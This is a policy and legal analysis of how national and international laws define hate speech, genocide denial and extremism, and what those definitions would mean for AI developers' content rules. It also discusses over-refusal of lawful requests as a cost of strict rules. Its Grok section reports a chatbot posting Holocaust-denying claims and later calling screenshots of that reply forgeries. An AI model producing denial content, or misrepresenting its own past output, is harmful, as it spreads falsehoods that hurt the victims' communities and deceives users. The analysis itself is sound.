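| India | Arguable: may promote ill-will | Arguable: may promote disharmony | Arguable: depends on malice |
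| Australia, section 18C | Probably no: a minor slight | Probably yes: humiliating | No: religion not covered |
| United States | No: protected | No: protected | No: protected |

The sources disagree most about the call for a boycott, even though it contains no insult. It is a call to discriminate, which is an offence under ICERD but is not covered by the EU decision. Girón and colleagues note that legal definitions often stress incitement to violence or crime and give less weight to exclusionary speech like this. Context could also change the verdict. If a popular mayor posted the call in a week when people were breaking Ruritanian shop windows, the case for treating it as a crime under German law or the Rabat Plan would be much stronger.

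Only the Indian rule could restrict the statement about the Blue Lamp. The Rabat Plan calls for the repeal of blasphemy laws, on the ground that freedom of religion does not include a right to have one's religion protected from criticism or ridicule. A developer that applied the Indian rule worldwide would restrict speech that the UN's experts want protected.

### Should a model use a criminal threshold?

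Most of the verdicts in the table are "no", and a study of real posts found something similar. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums*, Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2023) took 488 posts from existing collections of toxic or hateful text and asked law students to judge them against eleven definitions from Canadian criminal law, Canadian human rights codes and platform policies. The students judged that only 22 posts (4.5%) met any of the definitions and that another 28 were unclear.

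The gap was widest for indirect hostility. Of the 30 posts from two collections of implicit or context-dependent hate speech, 16 had earlier been labelled hateful, but the students found no violations among them. In one post, the writer asked how anyone could lend money to a person "who can be deported at will". The researchers classed it as discrimination but not hate speech. The samples are small, and the students were not judges, but the result suggests that a model using a legal threshold would write a lot of material that other people call hateful.

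Besides intent, criminal tests depend on other facts a model doesn't have. A court judges words after someone has published them, and can hear evidence about who read them and what happened next. A model asked for a leaflet must decide before the leaflet exists, so it can assess the content but can only guess at the audience's size and the likelihood of harm. Any one leaflet is unlikely to cause violence, so a model that applied the likelihood test literally might write thousands of similar leaflets for different people without ever reaching the threshold.

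Criminal law can also be too broad for a model to copy. In Canada, England and India, prosecutors need official consent to bring some or all of these charges. This check lets legislators word offences more broadly than they expect the police to enforce them. A model has no such check, so if it applied India's "ill-will" wording to every request, it could refuse a rude joke about a neighbouring state.

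A criminal threshold also doesn't help developers decide how to handle speech that, in the Rabat Plan's terms, is lawful but still raises concerns about "tolerance, civility and respect for the rights of others". But developers shouldn't ignore that threshold, because if people do much of their writing with AI models, rules far stricter than the law could make lawful opinions harder to express.

The best argument for using legal definitions is still that they are public and courts have tested them. Lawyers have argued over Canada's definition of hatred since 1990, and the court's rulings on the four flyers in *Whatcott* show what counts as hatred more clearly than an abstract rule could.

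This is a good reason to borrow a court's explanation of "hatred", but the developer need not copy the requirements for a conviction. For example, it could keep Canada's meaning of hatred and drop "wilfully", or set a lower bar for material that a user plans to distribute widely. The civil test in *Whatcott* is a closer fit than the criminal one because it depends on a text's likely effect and does not require proof of the writer's intent.

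Courts have also tested some countries' definitions more than others. OHCHR describes the case law on incitement worldwide as "scarce and ad hoc". The experts at Rabat also found that many states fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws against minorities, so a definition's use in court is not always a reason to adopt it. Even in Canada, the offence of promoting hatred with symbols has been in force only since July 2026, so a developer that adopted its wording now would have little or no case law to explain it.

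## How do countries define denial of genocide and other atrocities?

A judge can decide whether a leaflet promotes hatred mostly by reading it, but deciding whether it denies a genocide also requires knowing that the killings took place and that they were genocide. Some legislatures name the atrocity in the law, while others require an earlier court judgment or leave the question to the judge. A developer writing a rule against denial for its model has to make the same choice.

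### Denying, minimising, justifying and distorting

The International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), a body of mostly European governments, adopted a non-binding working definition of Holocaust denial and distortion in 2013. It defines denial as any attempt to claim that the Holocaust did not take place. Denial may also include publicly doubting that the killing was intentional or that the main methods, such as gas chambers and mass shootings, were used. Someone who accepts that many Jews died in the camps but blames typhus is therefore a denier under this definition.

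Distortion means accepting that an event happened but misrepresenting it. IHRA's examples include excusing the Holocaust, grossly understating the number of victims, blaming Jews for their own genocide, presenting the Holocaust as a good thing, and shifting responsibility for the Nazi camps to other nations. IHRA treats minimising and justifying as forms of distortion, whereas many criminal laws list them alongside denial as separate acts.

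Minimising is hard to identify because honest historians also revise death tolls downwards. For decades a memorial at Auschwitz gave a Soviet figure of four million dead. Franciszek Piper, a historian at the Auschwitz museum, put the number at about 1.1 million, which is now the standard estimate. A model that treated every lower number as minimising would refuse to help with research like his. The IHRA definition avoids this by covering only gross understatement "in contradiction to reliable sources", so a model applying it has to know which sources are reliable.

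Someone can justify an atrocity without making a factual error. For example, a user who asks for a poem celebrating the killers of Srebrenica might have every name and date right. A rule that only required accuracy would not prohibit the poem.

The UN General Assembly adopted most of IHRA's wording in resolution 76/250 of January 2022. The resolution passed without a vote, though Iran dissociated itself. It urges states and social media companies to act against Holocaust denial. It isn't binding, but it gives the wording the support of far more governments than IHRA has members. Both texts cover only the Holocaust. A developer can apply the same categories to Rwanda or Srebrenica, but that part of its rule would be the developer's own definition.

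### Which atrocities do the laws cover?

Holocaust denial is a crime in 14 EU countries, according to The Guardian's *French Authorities Investigate Alleged Holocaust Denial Posts on Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2025). The table compares the main denial laws in Europe with those of Canada, Rwanda and the United States.

| Law | Atrocities covered | Acts covered | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Gayssot Act (1990) | Nazi-era crimes against humanity, as the Nuremberg Charter defines them | Contesting that they happened | The perpetrator belonged to an organisation declared criminal at Nuremberg, or a French or international court convicted them |
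| France, 2017 extension | Other genocides, crimes against humanity, war crimes and enslavement | Denying, grossly minimising or grossly trivialising | A French or international court has convicted someone of the crime |
| Germany, section 130(3) | Genocidal acts under Nazi rule | Approving, denying or downplaying | Capable of disturbing the public peace |
| Germany, section 130(5) (2022) | Other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes | Approving, denying or grossly downplaying | Capable of inciting hatred or violence and disturbing the public peace |
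| EU Framework Decision (2008) | Nazi crimes; genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes under the Rome Statute | Condoning, denying or grossly trivialising | Likely to incite violence or hatred |
| Canada, section 319(2.1) (2022) | The Holocaust | Condoning, denying or downplaying | Wilfully promotes antisemitism, outside private conversation |
| Rwanda (2018) | Genocide, chiefly that of the Tutsi in 1994 | Denying, minimising or justifying | In public |
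| Bosnia and Herzegovina (2021) | Genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes that a court has established in a final judgment | Condoning, denying, grossly trivialising or justifying | Likely to incite violence or hatred |
| United States | None | None | Speech is protected by default |

The original French offence covers only "contesting" Nazi crimes, but French courts have read the word broadly. In *Proposition de loi (n° 575) visant à lutter contre les formes renouvelées*, a draft report for the National Assembly, Yadan (2026) explains that deniers now phrase their claims less directly to escape prosecution, and that France's highest criminal court has interpreted the offence to cover these claims. Her bill would write this case law into the statute by expressly treating minimising or trivialising the crimes as contesting them. The Senate is also due to debate a government bill on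 racism and antisemitism on December 14, 2026, according to Public Sénat's *Le projet de loi de lutte contre le racisme et l’antisémitisme* (2026).

Yadan's bill also proposed an offence of calling for the "negation" of a state. Like the Bundesrat's proposal about Israel's right to exist, this offence concerns a political claim about a country and has little to do with denying an atrocity. A developer that adopted "denial as French law defines it" would need to specify whether it meant denying an atrocity or calling for the negation of a state.

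German judges treat denial and downplaying differently. In 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court let stand the conviction of the Holocaust denier Ursula Haverbeck, reasoning that denying the genocide itself indicates a risk to the public peace. On the same day it overturned another person's conviction for downplaying Nazi crimes, because the lower courts had not shown any such risk. A rule based on section 130(3) alone would lose this distinction, since the section lists the two acts side by side.

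The EU decision lets member states limit the offences of denial and gross trivialisation to crimes that a final court ruling has established. They can accept rulings from their own courts and international courts, or from international courts only. They can't limit the offence of condoning an atrocity in this way. For atrocities outside the Nazi period, France requires that a court has already convicted someone of the crime being denied, and in December 2024 a Paris court used the extended law to fine the writer Charles Onana over a book about Rwanda. Germany left the requirement out of its 2022 offence, so a German judge may have to decide whether a recent massacre was a war crime before deciding whether someone denied it.

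Rwanda's law describes denial in more detail than the others. It covers stating that the genocide was not a genocide, claiming that nobody planned it, and supporting the theory of a "double genocide", in which Hutu and Tutsi were victims of two equivalent crimes. It would clearly cover the leaflet that calls the killings an ordinary civil war, which was hard to classify under OpenAI's rules. But broad wording also covers statements that do not deny genocide. Victoire Ingabire, an opposition politician, said at the Kigali genocide memorial in 2010 that Hutu victims should be remembered too. Rwandan courts convicted her of offences including minimising the genocide under an earlier law. In 2017 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found that Rwanda had violated her freedom of expression.

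The High Representative, the international official who oversees the 1995 peace agreement, imposed Bosnia's denial law in July 2021 after years of deadlock in the country's parliament. Lawmakers in Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of the country, responded by voting not to apply it.

American law protects denial because its free-speech protections have no general exception for false statements. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. American judges can still recognise historical facts. In 1981 a Holocaust survivor sued a group that had offered a reward for proof that the Nazis gassed Jews at Auschwitz, and a California judge accepted the gassings as fact without further evidence.

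Turkey has prosecuted people for affirming a genocide. From 1915 the Ottoman government deported and killed Armenians; estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. Turkey accepts that many died but rejects the word "genocide". Article 301 of its penal code punishes insults to the Turkish nation. In 2007 an Istanbul court used it to convict two editors of the newspaper *Agos* for reprinting an interview in which their murdered colleague Hrant Dink had called the killings genocide. In 2011, in a case brought by the historian Taner Akçam, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 301 was too vague for people to foresee what it prohibited. A model told only to "follow local law on genocide" might avoid telling users in Istanbul that the killings were genocide, although most genocide scholars accept that they were.

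### Why do courts accept some denial laws and reject others?

Robert Faurisson, a former literature professor, told a French magazine in 1990 that he did not believe in the Nazi gas chambers. A Paris court convicted him under the Gayssot Act, and he complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the ICCPR. In *Faurisson v. France* (1996), the committee found no violation. It reasoned that his statements were likely to strengthen antisemitic feeling, and that France could restrict them so that Jewish people could live without fear of antisemitism. The committee ruled only on his conviction and accepted that the Act might violate the ICCPR in other circumstances. Some members wrote separately that the Act was too broad because it did not require that a statement be intended or likely to incite hatred.

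The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Garaudy v. France* (2003), a case about a book that disputed the Holocaust. In the passage that Yadan quotes, the court called denial one of the most acute forms of racial defamation of Jews and of incitement to hatred against them. It held that the real purpose of such a book was to rehabilitate the Nazi regime and accuse the victims of falsifying history, so it was not historical research.

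The Human Rights Committee objected to laws about historical opinions in General Comment 34 (2011), which interprets the covenant's article on free expression. It wrote that the covenant "does not permit general prohibition of expressions of an erroneous opinion" about past events, and cited *Faurisson* in a footnote on "memory laws". The comment is compatible with the earlier decision in *Faurisson* if a state may punish denial that stirs up hatred but not people who are merely wrong about history. The Gayssot Act is hard to reconcile with this reading because it contains no test of incitement.

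*Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) depended on the same distinction. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, called the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland in 2005. He accepted that massacres and deportations had happened but denied that they were genocide. Swiss law covers denial of genocide without listing any events, and the Swiss courts convicted him partly because they found a broad consensus that the genocide had happened.

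The European Court's Grand Chamber ruled by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. The majority found that he had spoken on a matter of public interest, in a country where the subject caused no particular tension, and had not called for hatred or intolerance. It did not decide whether the events of 1915 were genocide. It treated Holocaust denial differently because, in its view, such denial always implies an antidemocratic and antisemitic ideology in countries with direct experience of Nazi crimes.

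Armenians can reasonably object that denial hurts them just as much, and that the court's test gives more protection to victims whose persecutors' ideology is still a recognised threat in Europe. The ruling's defenders can answer that the test concerns the likely effect of the speech and does not rank the victims' suffering. Like the criminal tests for hate speech, the court's test depends on context that a model rarely has.

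France's Constitutional Council, which reviews whether laws are constitutional, was more concerned with who had established the crime. The French parliament recognised the Armenian genocide in 2001 and later passed a law against denying genocides that French law recognised. The council struck down the denial law in 2012, holding that parliament could not punish people for disputing crimes that parliament itself had recognised and classified. In January 2017 it struck out part of an extension of the denial offence to other atrocities. That part would have covered denial that incited hatred, even if no court had convicted anyone of the underlying crime. The council noted that other offences already covered incitement to hatred, and that the provision would leave people unsure what they could lawfully say about events still open to historical debate.

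These rulings limit what states may punish, but the concern about banning mistakes also applies to a model. A strict ban on false statements about atrocities could block a novelist's dialogue for a denier character, or a teacher's worksheet of false claims for pupils to rebut.

### The Grok case

A French investigation is now testing how denial law applies to a chatbot. On November 17, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into his social network X, replied in French beneath a post by a convicted Holocaust denier. According to The Guardian, the reply described the gas chambers at Auschwitz as "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". It also claimed that the traces of cyanide were too small for repeated gassings, according to LDH and SOS Racisme's *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025). It blamed the survival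 of the accepted "narrative" on restrictive laws, one-sided teaching and a cultural taboo. Other posts referred to "lobbies" with influence over the media, and *France investigates Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims* (Adamson, 2025) adds that Grok listed Jewish public figures.

The quoted reply is denial under IHRA's definition because it disputes one of the main methods of killing. It doesn't state that the Holocaust never happened, so a model with a rule against only that claim might still have written it. OpenAI's default of truthfulness would have ruled out the reply unless a user had asked for a false account.

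The post was still online two days later and had a million views, according to The Times of Israel's *French authorities probing Grok AI over ‘Holocaust-denying comments’*. After the Auschwitz Museum challenged the post, Grok called the Holocaust "indisputable" in further posts, though in at least one it claimed that the screenshots of the original were forgeries. Three French ministers reported the content to the Paris prosecutor. The French human rights organisation LDH and the anti-racism group SOS Racisme filed a criminal complaint for contesting crimes against humanity. LDH's president called the complaint unusual because a chatbot had produced the words.

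The prosecutor's office added the posts to an existing investigation, which had started with two reports in January 2025 alleging that someone had used X's algorithm for foreign interference (Parquet de Paris, 2025). Investigators searched X's Paris offices on February 3, 2026. That day, the Paris prosecutor listed seven suspected offences, including denial (Beccuau, 2026). The others concerned sexual images of children, sexual deepfakes, data extraction, interference with a data system and running an illegal platform. The search is therefore weak evidence of how seriously prosecutors take the denial allegation on its own.

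X denied wrongdoing and called the search "politicised" (Borowski, 2026, *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts?*). Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews on April 20, but neither attended. The US Department of Justice had reportedly declined to help the French investigators, citing the First Amendment.

On May 6 the prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Beccuau (2026) now listed nine suspected offences, including denial "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". She asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that precedes any trial. If they did not answer a summons, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens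 judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

The judges had apparently not taken that step by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that, in a book due out in September, Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was still calling for a formal investigation of Musk. No court has ruled on whether the posts broke the law.

The February press release cited reports about Grok as a reason for widening the investigation, but did not name the chatbot in its list of offences. The new wording may mean that prosecutors see the chatbot as a tool and still need to identify a person or company that committed the offence. That would be difficult, because the Gayssot Act was written for people who publish their own opinions, and nobody at xAI seems to have chosen these words. Prosecutors may rely on what the company failed to do. Emirates 24/7's *Why French prosecutors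 are investigating Elon Musk’s X* reports that experts they consulted thought safeguards could have prevented Grok's harmful output, including content glorifying crimes against humanity.

### Three possible anchors

A developer that wants its denial rule to cover more than the Holocaust could base the rule on court judgments, recognition by states, or scholarly consensus. The table shows whether each standard would cover denial of three atrocities. One is the Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, in which Bosnian Serb forces killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys.

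| Anchor | Holocaust | Srebrenica | Armenian genocide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court judgment | Yes: the Nuremberg judgment of 1946 and many later trials | Yes: the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) both found genocide | No: no international court has ruled |
| State recognition | Yes: nearly universal | Disputed: 84 states backed a 2024 UN resolution on the genocide, 19 opposed it and 68 abstained | Disputed: more than 30 states recognise it, and Turkey rejects it |
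| Scholarly consensus | Yes | Yes, with some dissent about the legal label | Yes, with a minority dissenting |

Court judgments are the most precise basis for defining denial. Judges hear evidence from both sides and publish their reasons, and a judgment covers named events and dates. The British government says courts should decide whether killings are genocide.

But whether a court has ruled on an atrocity depends on jurisdiction and timing. No international criminal court existed in 1915, and an Ottoman court-martial convicted leading officials in 1919, before anyone had coined the word "genocide". The Yugoslavia tribunal's first genocide conviction for Srebrenica came in 2001, so for six years a court-based rule would have allowed a leaflet denying the genocide. The Nuremberg judgment did not convict anyone of genocide as a separate crime, so a rule that required a judgment using that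 word would have to rely on later trials for the Holocaust.

State recognition is the weakest basis for deciding what happened. Governments weigh alliances as well as evidence, as the United States seems to have done before President Biden recognised the Armenian genocide in 2021. US relations with Turkey had changed over the preceding decade, while the evidence had stayed almost the same. Recognition is still useful when a user asks what governments think, because the model can list which ones recognise a genocide.

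Scholarly consensus gives the most sensible results in the table, but someone has to establish that it exists. In 2013, at an earlier stage of the *Perinçek* case, a lower chamber of the European Court doubted that there could even be a general consensus on whether events were genocide. It reasoned that genocide is a narrow legal concept and that historical research is always open to debate.

A developer could deal with much of this by separating the events from the legal label. Historians can establish that the deportations of 1915 took place and roughly how many people died, so a rule could treat claims that contradict their findings as denial. Whether the deportations were genocide also depends on a legal test of intent. If a user asked for a leaflet arguing that they were a crime against humanity but not genocide, the model could write it under a rule that covers only the events, and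 could refuse under a rule that also covers the label. Many Armenians would regard writing the leaflet as a failure, because Turkish governments have long admitted deaths in order to deny the genocide.

### Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed Hamas's attack of October 7, 2023, shows how outside institutions' definitions can be used while the arguments are unsettled. The Genocide Convention of 1948 requires an "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The International Court of Justice infers that intent from a pattern of conduct only if no other explanation is reasonable. Much of the dispute is about whether Israel's conduct has another reasonable explanation, such as an effort to defeat Hamas and free the hostages.

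The International Association of Genocide Scholars affirmed the Armenian genocide in 1997. On August 31, 2025, it passed a resolution concluding that Israel's actions met the Genocide Convention's definition of genocide. About 28% of its roughly 500 members voted, 86% of them in favour, so about a quarter of the membership voted for it. Israel's foreign ministry called the resolution disgraceful and accused the association of relying on Hamas's claims. Sara Brown, a member who opposed it, complained that the leadership had not held the usual discussion beforehand. Other critics pointed out that activists and others without expertise in genocide could join.

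The vote is much weaker evidence of consensus than decades of research on the Armenian case, though the low turnout does not show that the other members disagreed. Individual scholars are also divided. The Israeli-American Holocaust historian Omer Bartov has concluded that Israel is committing genocide, while Norman Goda, another Holocaust historian, rejects the charge.

In September 2025 a UN commission of inquiry, led by the former UN human rights chief Navi Pillay, found that Israel had committed four of the five acts in the Genocide Convention with genocidal intent, including killing and imposing living conditions calculated to destroy the group. The commission considered such intent the only reasonable inference from the evidence. Israel rejected the report as "distorted and false". It says it is fighting Hamas in self-defence and tries to limit harm to civilians. The commission's members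 are independent experts, so their finding is not a court judgment or the position of the UN as a whole.

South Africa brought a case against Israel at the ICJ in December 2023 under the Genocide Convention. In January 2024 the court found that at least some of the rights South Africa claimed for Palestinians under the convention were plausible, and it ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and allow in aid. It issued further orders in March and May. The court later extended Israel's deadline for its written defence into 2026, and it has not decided whether genocide took place.

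A rule based on court judgments would therefore treat neither answer as denial. Under a rule based on state recognition, the result would depend on which governments the developer counted. If a developer took the scholars' resolution as proof of consensus, its model would refuse to help a student argue Israel's side in a debate, even though the ICJ is still hearing the same argument.

The model can still discuss the war without a ruling on genocide. It can correct a user who claims that no civilians have died in Gaza, or that Hamas killed no civilians on October 7. If the user asks whether the war is genocide, it can explain the test of intent, report the commission's finding and Israel's reply, and add that the court has not yet ruled.

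## How do countries define extremism and decide which groups to list?

A government can define extremism by its features, such as hostility to democracy, or publish a list of named groups. A definition can apply to a new group, but someone has to judge whether the group fits. A list avoids that judgement, but governments can take years to add a name, and they list some kinds of group far more readily than others.

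Neither method determines what a model may write. A historian might ask how ISIS recruited teenagers, and an ISIS recruiter might ask for a post aimed at teenagers. Both requests involve the same listed group, so a developer that borrows a list still has to decide which kinds of help to forbid.

### Britain's two definitions

The British government published a definition of extremism in 2011 as part of Prevent, its programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists, and replaced it in March 2024. The table compares the 2011 wording, as given in Open Rights Group's *Prevent strategy 2011*, with the UK government's *New definition of extremism (2024)*.

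| Element | 2011 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "Vocal or active opposition" | Promoting or advancing an ideology based on violence, hatred or intolerance |
| What is under threat | "Fundamental British values", including democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty and tolerance of different faiths | Other people's fundamental rights; the UK's liberal parliamentary democracy |
| Helping others | Not mentioned | Intentionally creating a "permissive environment" for people who pursue those aims |
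| Examples | Calls for the death of members of the armed forces | A long list, including glorifying violence to deter people from taking part in democracy |
| Exclusions | None in the definition | Lawful debate, protest, campaigning, art and comedy; simply holding a belief |

Suppose a user asks for a speech arguing that Parliament should vote to replace elected politicians with a panel of experts. The 2011 definition covers the speech because it is vocal opposition to democracy. The 2024 definition probably doesn't, because the speaker's ideology isn't based on violence, hatred or intolerance, and the speaker wants to change the system lawfully. A footnote to the 2024 text counts the monarch as part of parliamentary democracy, so even people who want a republic depend on the exclusion for those who seek constitutional change by democratic means.

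The 2024 text is clearer but would be hard for a chatbot to apply. Officials should look first at a person's intention. If that is unclear, they look for a pattern of behaviour, which the UK government typically takes to be three or more instances within six months, but a chatbot often has only one request from a stranger to assess. The examples of a permissive environment include giving extremists an "uncritical platform", which could describe a chatbot that writes a speech for one of them. It could also describe a chatbot that plays a fascist character in a novelist's draft, unless the exclusion for literature applies.

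The UK government's definition of extremism was written to help departments avoid funding extremists or lending them legitimacy. It is not set out in statute and creates no crime. RUSI's *Redefining Extremism* reports the concern of Jonathan Hall, a government-appointed reviewer of security law, that a group named as extremist would have no appeal body. The group could still go to court, at considerable expense.

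The current British government has kept its predecessor's definition of extremism. One minister told the House of Lords in February 2026 that there were no plans to change it (Parallel Parliament, *Counter-Extremism Strategy Debate*, 2026), and another said in March that the government was embedding it across departments (Parallel Parliament, *Radicalism*, 2026). But the government has no formal way to designate a domestic group as extremist if the group's activity falls short of terrorism. When an MP asked for one, in an exchange published by Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the police already had a range of powers. A developer that adopts the British definition therefore has to decide for itself which groups meet it.

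### Germany and the AfD

German authorities ask whether a group is working against the "free democratic basic order", the core of the country's constitution. In a 2017 ruling on the neo-Nazi party NPD, the Federal Constitutional Court identified that core as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. A group can work against these principles without using or advocating violence. A party that campaigned peacefully to deny equal citizenship to Germans of foreign descent would meet the test, though OpenAI's rule on extremism would probably not cover it.

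Germany sets different thresholds for surveilling a party and for banning it. The domestic intelligence service can classify a party as a suspected extremist case or as confirmed extremist, and each step makes surveillance easier to justify. Only the Constitutional Court can ban a party, and it must find that the party is hostile to the constitution and has some prospect of achieving its aims. The court found the NPD hostile to the constitution but too weak to ban.

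On May 2, 2025, the intelligence service classified Alternative for Germany (AfD) as a confirmed right-wing extremist party. The AfD had won about 21% of the vote in that February's federal election. The service objected mainly to the party's view that ancestry determines who belongs to the German people, which it considered incompatible with human dignity. The AfD sued, and within a week the service agreed to suspend the classification while a Cologne administrative court considered an urgent application. In February 2026 the court barred the service from using the classification until the main case is decided. The AfD remains a suspected case, a label that a higher court upheld in 2024.

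Suppose a developer told its model not to help groups that German authorities classify as extremist, and a user asked for an AfD election leaflet. Applying the rule would require knowing which classification counts and whether a court has suspended it. Even a confirmed classification would not make the leaflet illegal to produce. The classification determines whom the state may monitor, so a model that refused because of it would be stricter than German law.

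### Russia

Russia's 2002 law on extremist activity combines a definition with lists. The definition covers many acts, including calls to overthrow the constitutional order by force, incitement of racial, national or religious discord, and claims that people are superior or inferior because of their religion. Incitement of *social* discord originally counted only if it involved violence or calls for violence, but amendments had removed that condition by 2007. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights, ruling on Russia's ban on the Jehovah's Witnesses, criticised the definition for covering conduct that involved no violence or hatred.

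Once a Russian court bans an organisation as extremist, taking part in its activities becomes a crime. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Meta temporarily allowed users in some countries to call for violence against Russian soldiers. A Moscow court then banned Facebook and Instagram, but not WhatsApp, for extremist activity, and the state's financial monitoring agency later added Meta to its list of terrorists and extremists. An AI model that had to refuse to help anyone on this list could not help Meta even with ordinary tasks, such as writing a job advert.

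In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" at a closed hearing. Nobody appeared for the defence, because no organisation of that name exists. The "movement" has no members, office or leader, so the authorities can treat almost anyone as part of it. Within months, a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days for wearing rainbow earrings, which it treated as an extremist symbol.

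Some of the language in the Russian definition, such as incitement to racial or religious hatred, also appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. A developer that compared only the wording might miss how much depends on the fact that the Russian definition does not require violence, and on the courts that apply the law.

### The United States and Antifa

The US Secretary of State keeps a list of foreign terrorist organisations. Federal law defines domestic terrorism as dangerous crimes that appear intended to intimidate civilians or influence the government, but no statute lets an official put an American group on an equivalent list. Such a list would be hard to defend in court because the Constitution protects free speech and association. Prosecutors instead charge members of violent domestic groups with ordinary crimes such as murder, conspiracy or possessing explosives.

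On September 22, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order designating Antifa, a loose movement of militant anti-fascists, as a "domestic terrorist organization". Three days later, in a memorandum, he told federal investigators to pursue the networks behind political violence. The memorandum listed anti-capitalism and hostility to traditional views on family among the common threads in that violence. The two documents changed what federal agencies investigate and how officials describe the movement, but they could not make it a crime to belong to Antifa or support it, since only Congress can do that. In October, prosecutors in Texas charged alleged members of an "Antifa cell" with material support for terrorism after a shooting at an immigration detention centre, under a law that doesn't require a listed group.

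That November, the State Department listed four European groups, including Germany's Antifa Ost, as foreign terrorist organisations. This step had more legal force, since knowingly giving the groups money or services is now a federal crime. A model told to refuse help to "groups the US has designated as terrorist" could apply the rule to those four groups or to everyone who calls themselves Antifa. Naming the Secretary of State's list in the rule would avoid this ambiguity.

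### How groups get on and off the lists

| List | Who adds a group | Test | Removal and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on ISIS and al-Qaida | A Security Council committee, by consensus of its 15 members | Association with ISIS, al-Qaida or their affiliates | A listed party can petition an independent Ombudsperson |
| US foreign terrorist organisations | The Secretary of State, after notifying Congress | A foreign group that engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or US security | Challenge in a federal appeals court within 30 days; petition for removal after two years |
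| EU terrorist list | The Council of the EU, unanimously | A prior decision by a national authority, such as a prosecution or conviction | Review at least every six months; challenge in the EU's courts |
| UK proscribed organisations | The Home Secretary, with the approval of both Houses of Parliament | A reasonable belief that the group is "concerned in terrorism" | Application to the Home Secretary, then appeal to a special commission |

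The UN has no general list of terrorist groups. Its terrorism sanctions began in 1999 with the Taliban and soon extended to al-Qaida, so a neo-Nazi group cannot qualify for the ISIS and al-Qaida list even if it carries out deadly attacks. Security Council members agree on sanctioning ISIS, but they have never agreed on a definition of terrorism that would allow a wider list.

The Security Council created the Ombudsperson in 2009, a year after the EU's highest court ruled in favour of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because of a UN listing. Kadi had never seen the evidence against him, and he stayed on the UN list until 2012. If the Ombudsperson now recommends removing a name, it comes off the list after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council.

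Courts have also reviewed the other lists. In 2014 the EU's General Court annulled the listing of Hamas because the Council had relied on press and internet reports for its reviews, but a higher court reversed that decision in 2017. The UK removed an Iranian opposition group, the People's Mujahedin, from its list in 2008 after the appeal commission called the government's refusal to remove it perverse. Governments can also remove groups for diplomatic reasons, as the United States did with Syria's Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in 2025.

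The speech that a listing restricts varies by country. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the US Supreme Court held that Americans could be punished for training a listed group in peaceful dispute resolution, but it left people free to praise such a group independently. British law goes further and makes it an offence to express an opinion that supports a proscribed group while reckless about whether this will encourage others to support it. A user who asks an AI for an essay defending Hamas could lawfully publish it in Chicago but commit a crime by posting it in Leeds, although both countries list Hamas.

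### Palestine Action

Britain's ban on Palestine Action has tested how broadly a terrorism list can be applied. The group, founded in 2020, aims to shut down the British operations of the Israeli-owned arms company Elbit Systems. Britain's definition of terrorism includes "serious damage to property" intended to influence the government or intimidate the public for a political cause, so an attack can qualify even if nobody is hurt. The High Court's *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026) records that the group had carried out 385 actions and that government experts assessed three of them as terrorism. Those three were attacks on defence companies' sites in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. During the Bristol attack, a police officer was struck with a sledgehammer and suffered a serious back injury.

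British officials had been considering a ban on Palestine Action since late 2024, and a panel from several departments unanimously supported one in March 2025. On June 20 activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military planes. The Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, confirmed her decision to ban the group the same day. Parliament approved an order that named the group and two other organisations, and the ban took effect on July 5, 2025.

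Huda Ammori, a co-founder of the group, challenged the ban, arguing that the Home Secretary should not have used her discretion to impose it. She did not dispute that the group was "concerned in terrorism", according to Kosmin (2026), one of the government's barristers.

In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban unlawful on two grounds. It held that Cooper had broken her own policy by counting the usefulness of the new criminal offences as a reason for the ban. It also found the ban disproportionate, because the group's terrorist acts had "not yet reached the level, scale and persistence" needed to justify such a severe restriction on free speech and association. The judges did not accept Ammori's description of the group as non-violent, citing its "Underground Manual", which advised readers to form secret cells and recommended sledgehammers.

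A UN expert on counter-terrorism intervened in the case to argue that there was an international consensus that acts like these were not terrorism. The court doubted that the consensus existed and said it would make no difference, because the Home Secretary had to apply the definition in the British statute. A developer doesn't have to use that definition for its model. It could choose a narrower international one, but the model might then help British users commit an offence.

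The ban stayed in force while the government appealed. On June 15, 2026, five judges unanimously ruled that it was lawful. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) explains that the High Court had given the Home Secretary too little leeway on national security and had paid too little attention to the group's escalating activity. The Court of Appeal also held that she had no duty to consult a group before banning it.

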